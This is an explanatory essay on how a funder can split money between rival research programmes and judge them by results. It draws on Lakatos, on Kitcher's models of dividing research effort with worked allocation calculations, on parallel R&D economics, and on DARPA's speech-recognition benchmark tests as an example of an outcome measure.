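# Allocating research funding across rival research programmes by measured outcomes

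## What it means to fund rival research programmes by results

To fund rival research programmes by results is to support several incompatible approaches to one problem, measure what each produces, and move money towards those that do better. The funder may be a government ministry, a research council, a charitable foundation or a company. It does not know which approach is right, and usually cannot find out without paying for more than one. It therefore spends money both to solve the problem and to learn where to spend next. These aims can conflict, because the approach that looks best today is not always the one the funder would learn most from supporting.

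### Research programmes, camps and rivals

The idea of a research programme comes from the philosopher of science Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. Scientists seldom drop a theory as soon as an observation contradicts it, and Lakatos thought they were right not to. The members of a research programme keep a small set of assumptions, the "hard core", and surround it with a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which they are free to change. In Newtonian physics, the core consists of the three laws of mechanics and the law of gravitation. The belt contains everything else needed to predict where a planet will appear in the sky, such as the masses and positions of other bodies and how the atmosphere bends light.

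If the core and the auxiliary hypotheses are all true, a certain observation should follow. When it fails to appear, at least one of them must be false, but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), scientists can still choose whether to give up the core or the auxiliary hypotheses. Members of a programme have decided in advance to look for the fault in the auxiliary hypotheses.

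Lakatos invented an example of how far this can go. A planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling it off course, calculates the unknown planet's position, and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet and sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he can still blame its instruments. Lakatos meant the example seriously. Each move gives the researchers something new to test, and a successful test would be a discovery that nobody would have looked for without Newton's laws.

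A programme also has what Lakatos called heuristics, or rules of method. The negative heuristic is the rule against changing the core. The positive heuristic is a loose set of suggestions for developing the belt, such as which simplification to remove next or which complication to add. The positive heuristic matters a lot to a funder because it is the nearest thing a programme has to a work plan, and members can follow it for years while ignoring results that do not fit.

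Members of good and bad programmes alike can always explain their failures, so a funder needs another way to tell the programmes apart. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, called a programme progressive if its theories lead to the discovery of new facts, and degenerating if its members devise theories only to accommodate facts they already know. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prediction counts as novel only if neither a rival programme nor conventional wisdom already yields it, so the test includes the kind of comparison a funder has to make anyway. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, Lakatos gave no details of how to measure degeneration and didn't say at what point it becomes fatal. A funder who wants to pay by results has to supply both the measure and the cutoff.

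A research programme is a line of work whose members keep certain core assumptions while they revise the rest. The researchers committed to one programme form a camp. The distinction matters because the funder pays camps but wants to learn about programmes. A gifted camp can keep a poor programme going for a long time. Lakatos thought it very difficult to defeat a programme backed by talented and imaginative scientists.

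Programmes are rivals when they address the same problem from assumptions that cannot all be right, or when they compete to be the method that people adopt. Competing methods may both work, as two manufacturing techniques may.

### A funder with two programmes

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money to spend in each round and two programmes, A and B, which cannot both be right about the problem. It starts by giving 50 units to each. A does better in the first round, so the funder moves 10 units from B to A, leaving 60 for A and 40 for B in the next round.

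A real funder must settle several parts of this story. To judge which programme has "done better", the funder needs an outcome measure, an observed quantity that it treats as evidence of how well a programme has done, such as the number of confirmed predictions or a score on a test that both camps take. The evaluator is the person, panel, test body or AI model that produces the score. The allocation rule is the stated procedure that turns scores into shares of the budget, here "move 10 units to the higher scorer". A review round is one full cycle of funding, measuring and reallocating.

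The cores of A and B may both be false, even though they cannot both be true. A long run of wins for A would show only that A is the better of the two programmes the funder happened to pay for.

### How this differs from grants, formulas and prizes

The familiar way to fund research competitively is the project grant. Researchers write proposals, reviewers score them, and the funder pays the winners in advance. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) describes grants as upfront payments for research output that nobody can fully specify beforehand; if the project fails, the funder cannot ask for its money back. A funder that spent its 100 units this way might read twenty proposals, some from programme A and some from programme B, and support the best ten. The split between A and B would then be a by-product of ten separate decisions based on the proposals' promise rather than on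 what either programme had achieved.

Renewal brings grants closer to funding by results. Azoulay and Li point out that most American life-science laboratories depend on repeated renewals of three-to-five-year grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Venture capitalists similarly invest a little at first and keep the option to stop. But a renewal panel judges whether a laboratory has done well enough to continue, without comparing its whole approach with the opposing one. The panel therefore has no reason to give the money to the other camp, even if that camp's approach has done better.

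Risks also combine differently across rival programmes than across many separate projects. A funder of many projects can tolerate a high failure rate because the failures are largely unconnected. Azoulay and Li imagine 200,000 long-shot projects to cure cancer, at $1 million each, and calculate an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds if the projects' chances are independent. (This figure requires a chance of roughly 0.001 percent per project. At the 0.00001 percent they print, it would be about 2 percent.) A and B are not independent, because if A's core is right then B's is wrong. Evidence against one is therefore usually some evidence for the other, and funding both is more a hedge against a mistaken assumption than a collection of separate bets.

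Formula funding goes to universities rather than to research programmes. Many governments give each university a block grant, a lump sum that it can spend as it sees fit, and some tie part of the sum to past research performance. Larrue, Guellec and Sgard, writing for the OECD, stress that this funding involves no direct selection of projects or programmes. Assessors may score individual departments, but the ministry pays the university as a whole. If a university employs researchers from both A and B, good papers from either group raise its income, and its managers decide who benefits. Such a formula can therefore shift money between universities without changing the balance between A and B.

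A prize goes to whoever first reaches a stated outcome. It appeals to sponsors because they pay only for success and need not choose whom to back. When Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 for a better film-recommendation algorithm, more than 2,000 teams entered, more than any grant programme could have supported. Netflix could run the contest because it had a large dataset to share and could rank entries by a single number, the error in their predictions. Azoulay and Li doubt that many research problems allow this. A prize would also be difficult to use with A and B because each camp would have to find its own money until it won, and the losing camp would get nothing, however close it came. The funder could not watch both programmes develop over several rounds, because it would not be paying for either to develop.

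When funding by results, the funder pays in advance, as with a grant, but also commits to a measure of success, as with a prize. That commitment is hard to make for exploratory research, which Azoulay and Li argue suits grants because nobody can state in advance what a solution will look like. A funder of A and B can handle that uncertainty only if it can score something short of the solution.

### The steps, and how each can fail

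The funder has six things to do, and the order matters, because each choice limits the ones after it.

1. Set the first shares, before either programme has results. A funder that starts B on 10 units and A on 90 may later mistake B's thin output for weakness; Azoulay and Li describe the same trap in neglected fields, where a lack of progress discourages funding and may itself come from a lack of funding.
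2. Choose the outcome measure. Researchers may raise the number without getting any nearer to a solution, for instance by squeezing publications out of weak projects when renewal depends on a publication count.
3. Choose the evaluators. The people best able to judge A's work tend to belong to A's camp, and the trade-off is awkward: Li found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants in their own fields but were also substantially better informed about them.
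4. Fix the allocation rule. Past scores may lead the funder to give more to a programme that has already done the easy part of its work, when the next unit of money would achieve more in the other.
5. Decide when to stop paying for a programme altogether. The funder can close a programme shortly before it comes good or keep one alive that never will, and Lakatos and his friend Paul Feyerabend disagreed about whether philosophy could offer any guidance on the point.
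6. Check whether the scheme helped. Without a comparison planned at the start, the funder cannot tell whether moving the money improved anything or whether the better programme would have pulled ahead regardless.

### When the task makes sense

Funding A and B by results is worth attempting only if they address the same problem. This is hard to establish because rival programmes often begin on different parts of a subject. In Lakatos's example from optics, Newton's first model, which treated light partly as particles, dealt with refraction, the bending of light, while Huygens's first wave model dealt with interference between waves. The programmes made incompatible claims about the same phenomena only as they grew. A funder that had ranked them at the start would have been comparing answers to different questions. If A and B still cover different parts of a subject, it makes sense to treat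 them as complementary and judge each on its own part.

Results also have to arrive while the funder can still act on them. Lakatos warned that programmes may take decades to get off the ground, and Azoulay and Li report similar lags between early medical research and its benefits. Suppose the funder reviews its allocations every three years and the first serious test of B is fifteen years away. The funder will then reallocate five times before it learns anything decisive, relying each time on interim signs of progress. This may be acceptable if there is good evidence that those signs predict eventual success. Without such evidence the funder is guessing at each review, and would probably do better to set the shares by judgement and leave them alone for longer.

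Both camps need a reason to accept the measure, though they need not be enthusiastic about it. It is enough that each camp can see, before anyone knows the scores, that the measure would count its successes as successes. On an influential reading of Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science, each camp's standards of assessment will always favour its own side. Even if that is too strong, the camps may disagree about how to count successes. The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed that scientists should accept whichever tradition has solved the most problems. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it is unclear whether explaining the motions of the planets solves one problem or eight, and the answer may depend on which tradition's standards are used.

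Finally, the funder must be able to move money without destroying the teams that lose it. People cannot move between programmes as easily as money can. Azoulay and Li cite evidence that established scientists are unlikely to change their research interests for small amounts of funding, though younger ones are more flexible. If the funder cuts B from 50 units to 20, B's laboratories may lose staff whom they cannot rehire when the scores recover, and A's camp may struggle to find enough trained people to use the extra 30. Alan Gregg, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, was already complaining in 1937 that the uncertainty of short-term grants "makes a mockery of long-term planning". How much a funder can safely move in one round depends on the size of the camps and their other income. A camp that consists of one laboratory with a single sponsor may not survive a cut that a larger camp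 would absorb by delaying a few appointments.

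## Setting the first shares before there are results

Before the first review round, the funder of A and B has no scores, only its own opinion of how likely each programme is to be right, say 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. In most cases it should still give B some of the 100 units, and it can use the reasons for doing so to work out how many.

### What to believe and what to work on

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) gives the standard argument for dividing researchers between rival theories. Kitcher, a philosopher, imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. At noon on 23 April, an experiment shifts the odds from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it. If every chemist works on the theory that the evidence favours, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news arrives. Each chemist has behaved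 reasonably, but anyone in charge of chemistry would think this a terrible use of chemists, because the two theories were almost level throughout and one of them always had nobody working on it.

Kitcher accepts that a scientist can believe one theory and work on another, but he doubts that this removes the problem. Someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has little reason to develop a theory she thinks is probably false until she considers what everyone else is working on. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could be large enough to move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift. This may have been unreasonable given the evidence at the time, but it benefited geology.

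A funder can get this benefit without asking anyone to be unreasonable, because it can pay some people to work on B without persuading A's camp to believe in B. Kitcher treated the ruler who directs research as a fiction, but *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) repeats the philosopher Alvin Goldman's objection that funding agencies already do part of that job. The approach also began with a real case, in which C. S. Peirce, whose 1879 paper Kitcher drew on, was advising the superintendent of the United States Coast Survey on how to divide resources among scientists.

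### Working out the split

The calculation needs a success function for each programme, which gives the programme's probability of solving the problem at each level of effort. Kitcher measures effort in workers, but a funder can use money. He assumes that the probability is zero when nobody works on the programme, rises with each added worker, and levels off at a ceiling, which is the chance that the programme would succeed with unlimited effort. He also assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two programmes cannot both succeed.

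For A and B the ceilings are 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose that each programme, if it is right, succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x/30) when it receives x units. The 30 sets how quickly returns diminish. A programme that is right has a 63 percent chance of success with 30 units, 86 percent with 60, and 95 percent with 90. If A gets x units and B gets the rest, the chance that one of them succeeds is:

P(x) = 0.7 × (1 − e^(−x/30)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100 − x)/30))

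To find the best x, the funder should compare marginal returns, meaning what the next unit of money would add to each programme's expected results. For A this is (0.7/30) × e^(−x/30), so A's first unit adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of success. B's first unit adds 1 point, so the first money should go to A. But each unit lowers the return on the next, and once A has about 25 units, another would add no more than B's first. From then on the funder should divide the money equally, because the two marginal returns are equal and fall at the same rate.

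A therefore finishes ahead of B by a fixed amount:

A's units − B's units = 30 × ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 25.4

With 100 units to spend, this means about 63 for A and 37 for B. At this split, the last unit in either programme adds about 0.29 percentage points to the chance of success, so the funder gains nothing by moving money. The chance of success is about 0.83, compared with 0.675 if everything goes to A. Giving everything to A does worse because A's hundredth unit adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, when the same unit would have added twelve times as much in B.

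The best split depends only on the ratio of the two credences. If the funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that both programmes are wrong, and so gives A a credence of 0.42 and B 0.18, the best split is still 63 to 37, although the chance of success falls to about 0.50. The lower chance is a reason to look for a third programme, but not to change the balance between A and B.

### How the answer moves

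If the funder's credence in A rises to 0.9, the best split becomes 83 to 17. B should get no funding only when that credence passes about 0.97, and most funders can't honestly claim to be that confident.

The best split also depends on how fast returns diminish. If they diminish three times as fast, so that 10 replaces 30 in the success functions, the best split is 54 to 46 in A's favour, because both programmes then have nearly all the money they can use. If they diminish half as fast, with 60 in place of 30, the best split is 75 to 25. At about 118, the whole budget should go to A, because A's marginal return never falls below B's.

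The two programmes may also respond to money at different speeds. If B needs twice as much money as A to make the same progress, B's share hardly changes, and the best split is 64 to 36. This is because B's early units of funding produce less progress, but its returns also last longer.

A's lead of 25 units does not depend on the size of the budget, so a funder with only 20 units, acting alone, should give them all to A. If other funders have already given A 100 units and B nothing, the same funder should give all 20 to B. The right split depends on the total going into each programme, so a funder needs to know what the others are paying for before it sets its own shares.

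### When there is too little money for two programmes

All these results assume that the first unit of funding is the most productive. Kitcher also considers programmes that need a critical mass. Their chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly once enough people have joined, and then levels off. In his version, a programme that has received a fraction u of the money it can use has 3u² − 2u³ times its maximum chance of success.

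If each programme levels off at 40 units, the funder can pay for both in full, and all splits that give each at least 40 are equally good. If they level off at 80, the best split is about 71 to 29, with a 0.77 chance of success. An equal split gives 0.68, slightly worse than the 0.70 from backing A alone. If they level off at 150, backing A alone succeeds with probability 0.52 and an equal split with only 0.26, because neither programme gets big enough to make much progress. In general, on Kitcher's assumptions, the funder should back only the likelier programme once a single programme could use the entire budget before levelling off.

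Matching the marginal returns is not a safe rule in such cases. With programmes that level off at 150 units, one split makes the marginal returns equal but gives the lowest chance of success. The funder therefore has to compare total returns. It probably can't measure the whole curve, but it can ask each camp for its smallest useful budget. A programme that must build an expensive instrument before it can test anything probably needs a critical mass, while one that runs many small studies probably does not.

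The calculation for theories is slightly different from the one for methods, because nobody may recognise the right theory until its rival has had a fair trial. Kitcher assigns a value of u₁ to putting everyone on the true theory, −u₁ to putting everyone on the false one, and a smaller amount, u₂, to dividing the work and settling the question. With credences of 0.7 in theory A and 0.3 in its rival, putting everyone on A has an expected value of 0.4u₁. If the budget is large enough to give both theories a full trial, dividing the work has an expected value of p × u₂, where p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its remaining difficulties. If u₂ is 60 percent of u₁, the funder should divide the work whenever p is above two-thirds. A funder that must act soon has more reason to put everyone on one theory, since u₁ is then large relative to u₂.

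### Leaving the division to scientists

A funder might hope that ambitious scientists will spread themselves across the methods without anyone setting shares. Kitcher shows how this could happen. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As more scientists join the more promising method, each one's chance of winning falls, and at some point a scientist would do better to join the less promising one. When both methods already have about as many people as they can use, the scientists divide roughly in proportion to the credences, or 70 to 30 for A and B.

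The example of A and B does not quite meet that condition, because B's chance of success is still far from levelling off at 30 people. If each unit of money is one scientist, the prize-seekers settle at about 85 on A and 15 on B, and succeed with probability 0.78. This is much better than if everyone chose A, but a funder setting the shares could reach 0.83. Where programmes need a critical mass, the scientists may never spread out, because one person leaving A cannot make B viable. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A funder can do the same by paying for a group rather than an individual.

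Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies this reasoning to the way science gives credit. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little or nothing. Strevens argues that this helps to allocate resources among research programmes. He compares it with a scheme that rewards each scientist for how much she adds to her programme's chance of success. Both encourage some scientists to work on the less promising programme, but the priority rule keeps more of them on the more promising one, which Strevens thinks is closer to the best division. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that this defence assumes findings can generally be replicated, which evidence about the reliability of published research gives reason to doubt.

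Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, raise a more basic problem with the models of Kitcher and Strevens, which assume that every scientist knows what all the others are working on and each programme's success function. They tested what happens without these assumptions by simulating 500 scientists who choose between an easier and a harder project with equal rewards and equal ceilings. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, which required a view of about 24 units, they divided themselves properly and most chose the harder project. When each could see only 12 units or less, a majority chose the easier one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. A scientist who sees few of her colleagues thinks the easier project is less crowded than it is, so she overestimates what she would add to it.

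Wrong beliefs about the success functions did less damage. The scientists' estimates of each project's difficulty were correct on average but varied from person to person, and between 1 and 7 percent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. This rose to nearly 12 percent when the gap in difficulty was larger. In these cases too many scientists chose the easier project, but with only 50 scientists, about 17 percent were misallocated and the excess was on the harder project.

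These results give a funder good reason not to rely on scientists to spread themselves across programmes. They are a weaker objection to a funder setting the shares itself, because it knows where its own money goes. But it does not know the success functions. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that a programme even has an objective probability of success between zero and one, since its basic assumptions are either sound or faulty. They suggest treating the probabilities as bets. The funder's 0.7 is then its own degree of confidence, and another funder could reasonably choose a different number.

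In the example of A and B, some errors in the success functions barely reduce the probability of success. If the funder uses a figure of 30 for diminishing returns when the true figure is 10 or 60, its 63–37 split does less than one percentage point worse than the best split. Mistaking the shape of the curve is much worse. If both programmes in fact need a critical mass and level off at 150 units, the same split succeeds with probability 0.31, when another split would have reached 0.52.

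### Paying for parallel attempts

Economists came to the same question through military research. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should run when it did not know which design would work. His case for running several is strongest when the technical advance is large, the uncertainty is considerable, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

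Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's 1961 example of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A test then shows whether the design is good, and needs another $50 million and 20 months, or poor, and needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being good. After the tests, the Air Force develops only one design, choosing a good one if it has one.

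| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second reduces the chance of having to finish a poor design. If a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million, building three is best.

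Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying the designs in turn. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if it proves poor, and then build another, up to three in all. This costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once costs $7.6 million more and saves about 15 months, so it is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than about half a million dollars. A funder in no hurry can start with the programme more likely to succeed and turn to the other if it disappoints. The more valuable the solution would be each year, the stronger the case for funding both now.

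This argument for starting several programmes differs from Kitcher's model, in which the money in each programme goes towards solving the problem. In the fighter example, much of the early money instead buys information about which design should get the large sums. A funder that expects an informative early test should therefore keep the first shares small and save most of the budget for later rounds, provided that its rule for those rounds lets it use what it learns.

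The atomic bomb project shows how unreliable a first ranking can be. American officials initially supported five ways of producing fissionable material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five methods by perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. An agency that had backed only its favourites might have lost a lot of time.

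### If nobody can predict what research will find

Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, argues that models like Kitcher's and Strevens's depend on a mistaken assumption, the "projection postulate", which holds that people can predict the content of future science with reasonable accuracy. Drawing on Paul Feyerabend, he argues that such predictions are much less reliable than supporters of planned research suppose. One of his examples is research on blackbody radiation, the radiation an object gives off because of its temperature. In 1910 this would have looked like research on quantum mechanics. Today it is also research on the greenhouse effect, but nobody who wanted to fund climate science in 1910 could have known to pay for it.

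The objection only partly succeeds against the calculation for A and B. The funder needs only a rough probability that each programme will solve a problem the funder can already describe, not a prediction of what either will discover. Even a rough probability may be too hard to estimate for a young programme, but the funder can split the money equally without one. The blackbody example seems to me a bigger problem for the list of programmes than for the shares, because the list may leave out the programme that turns out to matter.

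*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) makes a related criticism. Kitcher and Strevens take the competing theories as given, but scientists also have to create new theories, which takes time away from work on the old ones. The economists would reply that the options are often already known. *The simple economics of research portfolios* describes many of the possible strategies for attacking scientific problems as publicly known. Where that is doubtful, the funder can keep some money for programmes not yet on its list. Holding back 10 of the 100 units lowers the chance that A or B succeeds from 0.83 to 0.80, which is a modest loss if there is a real chance that both are wrong.

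Shaw tentatively suggests distributing funds by lottery instead. *Funding Science by Lottery* argues that reviewers favour the familiar while the value of a line of research changes over time, and that random choice can counteract this bias. Some funders already select proposals partly by chance. *Mavericks and Lotteries* lists the Health Research Council of New Zealand's Explorer Grants, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme, and the Seed Projects of another New Zealand programme, all of which aim to encourage novel ideas.

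A lottery works better for many small projects than for two large programmes. If the funder tossed a coin and gave the winner all 100 units, the chance of success would be 0.48, compared with 0.81 for an equal split. The funder could instead draw individual proposals at random, but then the size of each camp would determine its share. If A's camp submitted 80 of every 100 eligible proposals, A could expect 80 percent of the money. To prevent this, the funder would have to draw separately within each programme, which would again require choosing how much each programme gets. Lotteries are a sensible way to pick projects within a programme's share, particularly when the only available reviewers belong to the dominant camp.

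### People move more slowly than money

The models also assume that the funder can find people to do the work, which Viola calls the assumption of painless transferability and thinks plainly false. A chemist who has always used X-ray crystallography might need a few weeks to prepare for model-building, but learning a new kind of experiment can take months. Viola concludes that a community can divide its work most easily when it trains and hires people, because it has to do most of that training and hiring anyway. A funder that wants a second programme should pay for doctoral places in it rather than try to convert the first programme's professors.

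If B's camp can use only 20 of its 37 units at first, the funder could give A 80 and still have a 0.80 chance of success. But it would do better in the long run to spend some of the other 17 units on training, since B will otherwise be just as short of people in the next round. The people a department hires also go on to choose their successors, so the first shares may be harder to reverse than they appear from the budget.

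Viola's example is the Human Brain Project, one of two flagship research projects funded by the European Commission. Its main strategy was to simulate the brain on computers, working up from single neurons. In July 2014, almost 800 European scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider, partly because they feared that the project would crowd out cognitive neuroscience, which works mainly in the other direction, from brain functions down to neurons. When a funder is that large, its first allocation can determine which approach still exists in ten years.

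### Choosing between the splits

A funder can defend setting the first shares equally, in proportion to its credences, or at the split that equalises marginal returns. The table gives the chance of success under each method, with 100 units to spend.

| Situation | Equal split | Credence-weighted | Best split | All on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences 0.7 and 0.3, as in the main example | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.827 (63 to 37) | 0.675 |
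| Credences 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.811 | 0.884 | 0.887 (83 to 17) | 0.868 |
| 0.7 and 0.3, returns diminish three times as fast | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.994 (54 to 46) | 0.700 |
| 0.7 and 0.3, returns diminish half as fast | 0.565 | 0.600 | 0.602 (75 to 25) | 0.568 |
| 0.7 and 0.3, critical mass, levelling off at 150 units | 0.259 | 0.346 | 0.519 (100 to 0) | 0.519 |

In the first four rows, where returns diminish from the start, the credence-weighted split is always within one percentage point of the best split. I would not spend much effort estimating success functions to gain that point. The funder's time is better spent finding out whether either programme needs a critical mass, since the last row shows that such a need can make any division a bad idea.

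An equal split requires no opinion about who is right. If exactly one of A and B is right and both respond to money as in the main example, an equal split succeeds with probability 0.81 whichever one it is. The credence-weighted split succeeds with probability 0.71 if the funder favours the wrong one. An equal split is also easier to defend to the camp that the funder doubts, and it makes the first comparison fairer. But when the funder has good grounds for strong confidence, it would do better to follow its credences. At credences of 0.9 and 0.1, an equal split lowers the chance of success by almost eight percentage points.

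## Choosing a measure that every programme can be scored on

Once the funder has set the first shares for A and B, it needs an outcome measure that works for both. This is harder than finding a good measure for each. If A's camp builds devices and B's camp develops theories, the funder may be able to judge each accurately but have no way to compare them.

### The main kinds of measure

The funder can use a common task, which is a fixed problem, dataset and score that all competing groups share. It can also judge each programme by the accuracy of its predictions, the findings that other laboratories have replicated, expert ratings, or counts of papers and citations.

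| Measure | When it arrives | Noise | How a camp can game it | Programmes it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a common task | Within weeks, once someone has built the test | Low if the test is large | Tuning its system to the test items | Those that can already produce a working system |
| Accuracy of predictions | When the outcomes are known, which may take weeks or decades | High if there are few predictions | Making easy or vague predictions | Those whose subject produces frequent, clear outcomes |
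| Replicated findings | Usually a year or more after the original study | Moderate, and high if the repeat studies are small | Concentrating on safe findings | Those with short, cheap experiments |
| Expert ratings | Within weeks, at any stage | High if the experts disagree | Cultivating the experts | Those that the experts already understand |
| Papers or citations | A year or two for papers, longer for citations | Low as a count, high as a sign of progress | Splitting its work into more papers | Large camps that publish often |

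The noise can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the long run 70 percent of A's predictions come true and 50 percent of B's. If each makes ten predictions, B will tie with A or beat it about a quarter of the time. With a hundred predictions, this happens about one time in 500, but few programmes can make a hundred clear predictions in one review round. Replication results are also noisy. If a real effect has an 80 percent chance of appearing each time someone repeats the study, it will appear in both of two repeats only 64 percent of the time.

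Citations are more plentiful, but their number depends on the size of the programme. If programme A has 80 researchers and programme B has 20, and each researcher writes one paper a year citing ten others from the same programme, A will collect four times as many citations as B. Dividing by the number of papers gives both programmes ten citations per paper. Neither figure helps the funder decide which programme is closer to solving the problem.

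A common task avoids some of these difficulties because every group attempts the same thing and the funder can make the test as long as it likes. The best-known example is the speech and language research funded by DARPA (at times called ARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

### Pierce's criticisms and the loss of funding

In the 1960s, John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, turned American funders against machine translation and speech recognition. He chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he complained that speech researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything for certain from them. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he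 wrote. According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, the report and the letter halted most American research in both fields.

The halt was not complete. In 1971, ARPA began a five-year programme on speech understanding with numerical targets. Reddy explains in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that a system had to handle connected speech from many speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with an error rate in meaning below 10 percent. Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) judges the programme's achievements limited and dates the agency's return to the field to 1984.

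Liberman credits the revival to Charles Wayne, who started a new speech recognition programme at DARPA in 1986. But in the workshop proceedings, Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, names Commander Allen Sears as the programme manager in February 1986, and Baumann (1987), in *Speech Recognition*, still does so in March 1987. At the 1986 workshop, Sears announced that David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards would manage performance evaluation. Sears therefore seems to have had a large part in starting the tests, whatever Wayne later did with them.

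### How the tests worked

The task, called Resource Management, was to recognise spoken questions and commands about naval ships. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) gives "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" as one example. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, wrote the sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The standards bureau, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose the test sentences and sent them to the competing groups.

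BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) took the first test in the spring of 1987. BBN's system needed training on each speaker's voice, while CMU's, called ANGEL, was meant to work for anyone. Each group used a different set of 100 recorded sentences and also tried its system on visitors who read aloud. In June 1988 the bureau specified a single set of 300 sentences for both kinds of system so that researchers could compare them directly. By then MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had joined. Pallett (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, also lists the research institute SRI among the early participants, with another MIT group and AT&T Bell Laboratories expected next.

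The main score was the word error rate. The bureau's software lined up each system's output with the correct sentence and counted the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions):

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct sentence

Suppose a system transcribes "How many ships were in Galveston May third" as "How many ships in Galveston May the third". It left out one word and added another, which is two errors in eight words, or a word error rate of 25 percent.

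Researchers used about half of the recordings to develop their systems, and the bureau kept the rest for testing, saving some for later rounds. It kept them back because a group that has seen the test can improve its score without improving its method. This protection was imperfect at first. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett (1987) acknowledged that BBN and CMU had both received the full set of written sentences, and that some of their systems' grammars had been fitted to a set that included the test sentences.

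The choice of sentences and the scoring also caused problems. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1988) reports that the October 1987 test reused 40 sentences that had given BBN's system trouble in March, to show progress on them, but nobody completed the analysis. The scoring software also looked for the alignment with the fewest errors, which made weak systems look better than they were. Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher, simulated a system with a true word error rate of about 181 percent, and the software's method put the figure at about 154 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a system can add any number of extra words. For a good system, the difference between the true and measured rates was negligible.

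### What the error rates show

The table gives the lowest word error rates from several tests. The October 1987 figure is the sum of the error types that Pallett considered representative of the best results. The 1990 figures come from *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990), and the 1997 and 1998 figures come from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998).

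| Date | Task | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Naval questions and commands | About 6.5% |
| June 1990 | The same, trained on each speaker's voice | 1.5% |
| June 1990 | The same, for any speaker | 4.3% |
| June 1990 | The same, for any speaker and without a grammar | 19.9% |
| 1995 | Radio business news, in a pilot study | 27% |
| 1997 | Broadcast news | 16.2% |
| 1998 | Broadcast news | 13.5% |

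The grammar in these tests listed which words could follow which. It cut the number of plausible next words from about 1,000 to about 60, and without it CMU's error rate in 1990 was more than four times as high. Error rates also rose when DARPA set harder tasks. By the winter of 1992–93 the groups were recognising text from the *Wall Street Journal*, with vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, 1993). A funder can follow progress within one task, but a rise in errors from one task to the next may only mean that the new task is harder.

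The 1990 results also show how much a score can depend on resources. When BBN and Lincoln Laboratory trained their systems on 2,400 sentences per speaker instead of 600, BBN's error rate fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percent and Lincoln's from 3.1 to 1.5 percent. Among systems designed to recognise any speaker, SRI's ranked behind those of CMU, AT&T and Lincoln on the standard training set. Extra recordings cut its error rate from 6.5 to 4.8 percent, which would have put it second, but NIST left that result out of its statistical comparisons because the other groups had trained on less data.

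The funder has given programme A 63 units and programme B 37, so A may score higher because it could afford more data or equipment. The funder can limit the resources each programme may use on the test, or ask both to report results at several levels of spending.

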